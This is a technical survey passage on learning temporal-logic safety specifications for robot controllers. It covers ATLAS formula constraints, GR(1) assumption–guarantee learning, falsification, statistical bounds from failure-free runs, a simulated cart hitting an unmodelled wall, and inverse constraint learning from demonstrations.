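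The tool ATLAS lets the user add conditions on the form of a linear-time formula, such as "it must mention R", and preferences, such as "use these facts as much as possible". It translates everything into MaxSAT, a variant of SAT in which some constraints are compulsory and the solver satisfies as many of the others as it can.

One test case was an algorithm meant to prevent two processes from being in a critical section at the same time. Given a good run, an ordinary learner could return a formula that described only where process 0 starts. More runs might not have helped, since every run starts there. The researchers asked for a formula of the form "always φ", where φ had no temporal operators and made as much use as possible of cs0 and cs1, the facts that each process is in the critical section. ATLAS returned G ¬(cs0 ∧ cs1), meaning that the processes are never both inside. The engineer's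 knowledge of which facts matter was used in place of a bad run.

ATLAS found an acceptable formula within three minutes for 113 of 138 problems with such conditions. Neider and Gavran's earlier tool, which had to list solutions until an acceptable one appeared, found one for 35. The problems came from the ATLAS researchers' own use cases, so the comparison probably favours ATLAS.

ATLAS can also loosen a rule that is too strict. A radiation machine needs a spreader in front of its X-ray beam, but the rule "in X-ray mode, the spreader is in place" forbids harmless moments while the machine changes mode. Starting from that rule and labelled runs, ATLAS can learn the weaker rule "in X-ray mode with the beam firing, the spreader is in place". Language-minimal formulas tend to reject harmless robots, so loosening them in the same way could help.

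These conditions concern only the graph of the formula, so they carry over to CTL almost unchanged. In the SAT encoding described earlier, "the formula must mention c" becomes x(1, c) ∨ … ∨ x(n, c). A further constraint must make every node part of the formula, since the solver could otherwise put c on an unused node. The only part that needs replacing is the one that evaluates formulas on runs; CTL uses the fixed-point rounds for models instead.

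If the engineer requires the formula to start with AG, forbids X and requires c to appear, then AG ¬c is the only language-minimal answer for the good model M and B = 3. ATLAS cannot guarantee language-minimality because it optimises a formula's form rather than the set of behaviours the formula accepts. Combining ATLAS's conditions with language-minimality looks promising.

At larger bounds, accidents such as AG(¬d → EG ¬d) can still appear in a longer learned formula. A more serious limitation is that the engineer must already suspect c.

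### Duties of the system and assumptions about the environment

A learned rule may also require something the controller cannot bring about. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned formula that requires a particular sender to eventually make a request. No controller can satisfy this formula, because the controller only receives requests.

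GR(1) formulas avoid this by stating that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system meets certain guarantees. The assumptions and the guarantees may each include a condition on the initial state, a condition that always holds, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The user declares which facts the environment controls, and the tool GR1MINE searches for these conditions. A bad run must satisfy all the assumptions and break a guarantee, so the tool cannot attribute a failure to the environment.

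Kouteili and colleagues also warn that minimal formulas may miss the intended behaviour. A developer who hopes to learn "every a is eventually followed by b" may get "a or not b", which describes only the first moment but happens to separate the examples. The fixed two-sided form rules out such answers.

GR1MINE found a formula for all 60 benchmarks whose original specification had the GR(1) form, and for 38 of 60 others. Each of these 98 formulas could be satisfied by some controller. Unconstrained ATLAS found 51 formulas, but no controller could satisfy 12 of them. These figures don't measure whether the formulas agree with the original specifications, and a formula that a controller can satisfy may still permit a collision. GR1MINE also needs bad runs, and the experiments supplied 20 for each benchmark.

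Assumptions about the environment and requirements on the robot are harder to combine in CTL. Take the requirement "if the person keeps leaving the doorway, the robot keeps docking", with l for "the doorway is clear" and d for "the robot is docked". The obvious translation is AG AF l → AG AF d. But if the person could block the doorway forever on even one run, AG AF l is false, and the whole formula is true however badly the robot behaves. The requirement is meant to apply to each run separately, which generally can't be expressed in CTL. One remedy is to let A and E range only over runs on which the environment behaves as assumed, as Clarke and colleagues did for fairness. Another is to use ATL, in which formulas can refer to the robot and the person separately.

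### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search for inputs that make a system break a given rule. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the rule is typically written in signal temporal logic, a linear-time logic for measured quantities such as speed. Each run's score, called its robustness, measures how far the run is from breaking the rule. For "always stay at least 0.5 metres from people", the score is the smallest distance to a person during the run, minus 0.5. The search changes the inputs to lower the score and stops when the score becomes negative. Unlike random testing, it can therefore use near misses to choose the next inputs.

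The survey describes FalsifyAI, a tool for systems with neural-network controllers. Its outer loop chooses starting inputs that exercise the network in new ways, and its inner loop searches near those inputs for lower scores. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) turns the search into an optimisation problem on a surrogate, an approximate model learned from the system's behaviour. A violation found on a surrogate may not occur in the real system, so it must be checked there.

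A confirmed violation is an observed negative, which passive learning lacks. But the search needs a rule to test against, and the survey notes that people have to write that rule by hand. If AG ¬c is already written, learning it again from the collisions is pointless. The violations are more useful for learning how collisions come about. For instance, if the log also shows whether the robot was carrying a load, the learner might find that collisions happen only when it is carrying one, and the engineer could forbid that situation before it leads to a collision.

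Robustness is a property of a single run, so a search based on it can refute AG ¬c (c never happens) but not AG EF d (the dock always stays reachable). To find a stranded robot, one would search for a state where it might be stuck, then use model checking to confirm that no route leads from that state to the dock.

The bad run also has to become a model, and doing this carelessly wastes the run. Suppose the robot leaves s0, collides, and stays where it is. As a separate model, the run is a line of two states ending in a loop. The smallest formulas that hold on M and fail on this line are EX d and EF d, because the line contains no dock, and neither formula forbids collisions. Adding the collision to M as an extra step from s0 works better. EX d and EF d hold on the resulting model, so the learner has to find another difference.

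### What clean runs certify

If a controller fails on a fraction r of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. After 300 runs without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions under which the runs took place, and the runs must be independent. A falsifier chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the bound does not apply when its search finds no failure. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives the probability that such a search finds no failure as the product of (1 − rᵢ), where rᵢ is the chance that run i fails given that no earlier run did. In practice these chances are usually unknown.

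A formula with a low error rate can still be wrong. Roy and Huang tested formulas learned with a faster version of their method, which compares only three rivals at a time and can stop too soon. On unrestricted runs, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In simulated environments, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The undetected formulas misjudged at most 0.2% of random runs, so the bound was correct, but random actions seldom led to the situations that mattered.

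### A wall that random tests miss

Aguilar Martín studied a case in which rare situations matter a lot. A program simulates a cart on a track, and a planner uses the simulation to decide how to drive. The real track has a wall that the simulation lacks. The simulation is otherwise exact, so it passes every test in which the cart stays away from the wall.

The tests drive the cart with random actions. The planner sees a large reward beyond the place where the wall stands and heads straight for it. Moving the wall further away makes it harder for the tests to find but doesn't help the planner:

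| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Chance that 300 runs all miss it | Planner's episodes that hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.97% | 4% | practically zero | all |
| 8 | 1.14% | 63% | 3% | all |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 49% | all |

With the wall at 8, the planner earned an average return of 0.02, compared with 17.77 when it had a correct simulation. So a statement such as "fewer than 1% of runs touch the wall" can be true of the tests even when the planner hits the wall every time.

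If no test touches the wall, a simulation with the wall and one without it give the same output on every tested input, so no score based on those outputs, however careful, can distinguish them. Aguilar Martín found that if the simulation and the real system respond smoothly enough to small changes, the tests do rule out an error as large as the wall's in part of the state space. That part contained only 1.9% of the points that the planner consulted.

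A CTL learner also overlooks the collision if it builds its model only from runs that never hit the wall. Testing should therefore include the controller's own runs as well as random ones, and should be repeated whenever training changes the controller.

Including the failure in the data is not always enough either. When language models wrote the simulations, GPT-5-series models inferred the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts if their data included contacts with a wall or a similar stop. They inferred it in none of 156 attempts when the rule was a region in the plane where a moving object gets stuck, even though the data included stuck objects. Most often they wrote a limit on one coordinate instead of a region.

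### What a demonstrator avoided

Inverse constraint learning tries to recover a ban from the behaviour of an expert who obeys it. Chou and colleagues' early version, described above, treats any route better than the expert's as forbidden. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common scheme that alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to maximise a known reward under the current ban. The second adjusts the ban to cover states that this policy visits but the expert avoids.

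The scheme usually has to run the policy in a simulator or in the world, where the policy may do what the ban should prevent. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. Their method learns from the demonstrations how the system responds to actions. It then computes small changes that would have earned the expert more reward, and treats the changed behaviour as forbidden without carrying it out. It also uses a standard condition for the best solution under a constraint. If the reward would still increase in some direction from the expert's chosen point, a constraint must be preventing the expert from moving that way. In simulated robot control, Zhang, Chou and Chiu report safer behaviour than earlier methods for fixed data, from less data. The hypothetical violations lie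 near the demonstrations, so dangers that no expert came close to remain unknown.

The method relies on two assumptions in place of examples of failure. The reward must include everything the expert wanted, and the expert must have been close to optimal at achieving it. If a driver avoids a street because it is ugly and the reward measures only travel time, the method will wrongly classify the street as forbidden.

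Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, relax the first assumption. Their method learns each expert's preferences together with the ban they all share. It assumes that an expert is more likely to take a route with a higher reward, and it forbids a state if doing so makes the observed routes sufficiently more likely.

Suppose three routes are equally good, but none of ten demonstrations uses the third. If all three were allowed, the chance of this would be (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%, so a ban on the third route is plausible. If the third route were much worse than the others, its absence would be only weak evidence of a ban.

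Forbidding a state that nobody visited cannot make the observed routes less likely, because it only removes alternatives. Only a threshold on the improvement in likelihood therefore stops the method from forbidding every unvisited state. This threshold serves the same purpose as the size bound for language-minimal formulas and has similar problems. On a 6 by 6 grid with 20 demonstrations, the method correctly forbade the water but also forbade several harmless cells that neither kind of expert had needed.

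The docking robot shows how much depends on the demonstrator's skill. Suppose the reward is for docking quickly, and R3 takes two steps to the dock where M takes one. If R3 is an expert, its detour suggests that the direct route is forbidden, so R3 becomes the good model and M the bad one. A smallest formula that separates them is ¬EX d, which bans docking at the first step. If R3 is merely slow, the ban is unjustified. Even if the direct route is dangerous, perhaps because the floor is wet, ¬EX d does not include the reason, and a useful ban would need "wet floor" among the recorded facts.

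The reward for a trained policy is known because engineers wrote it. But the policy's own behaviour cannot serve as the expert demonstrations. If training succeeded, the policy already does whatever earns the most reward, so its behaviour contains no examples of forgoing reward for safety. The demonstrations have to come from someone who obeyed a rule that the reward leaves out.
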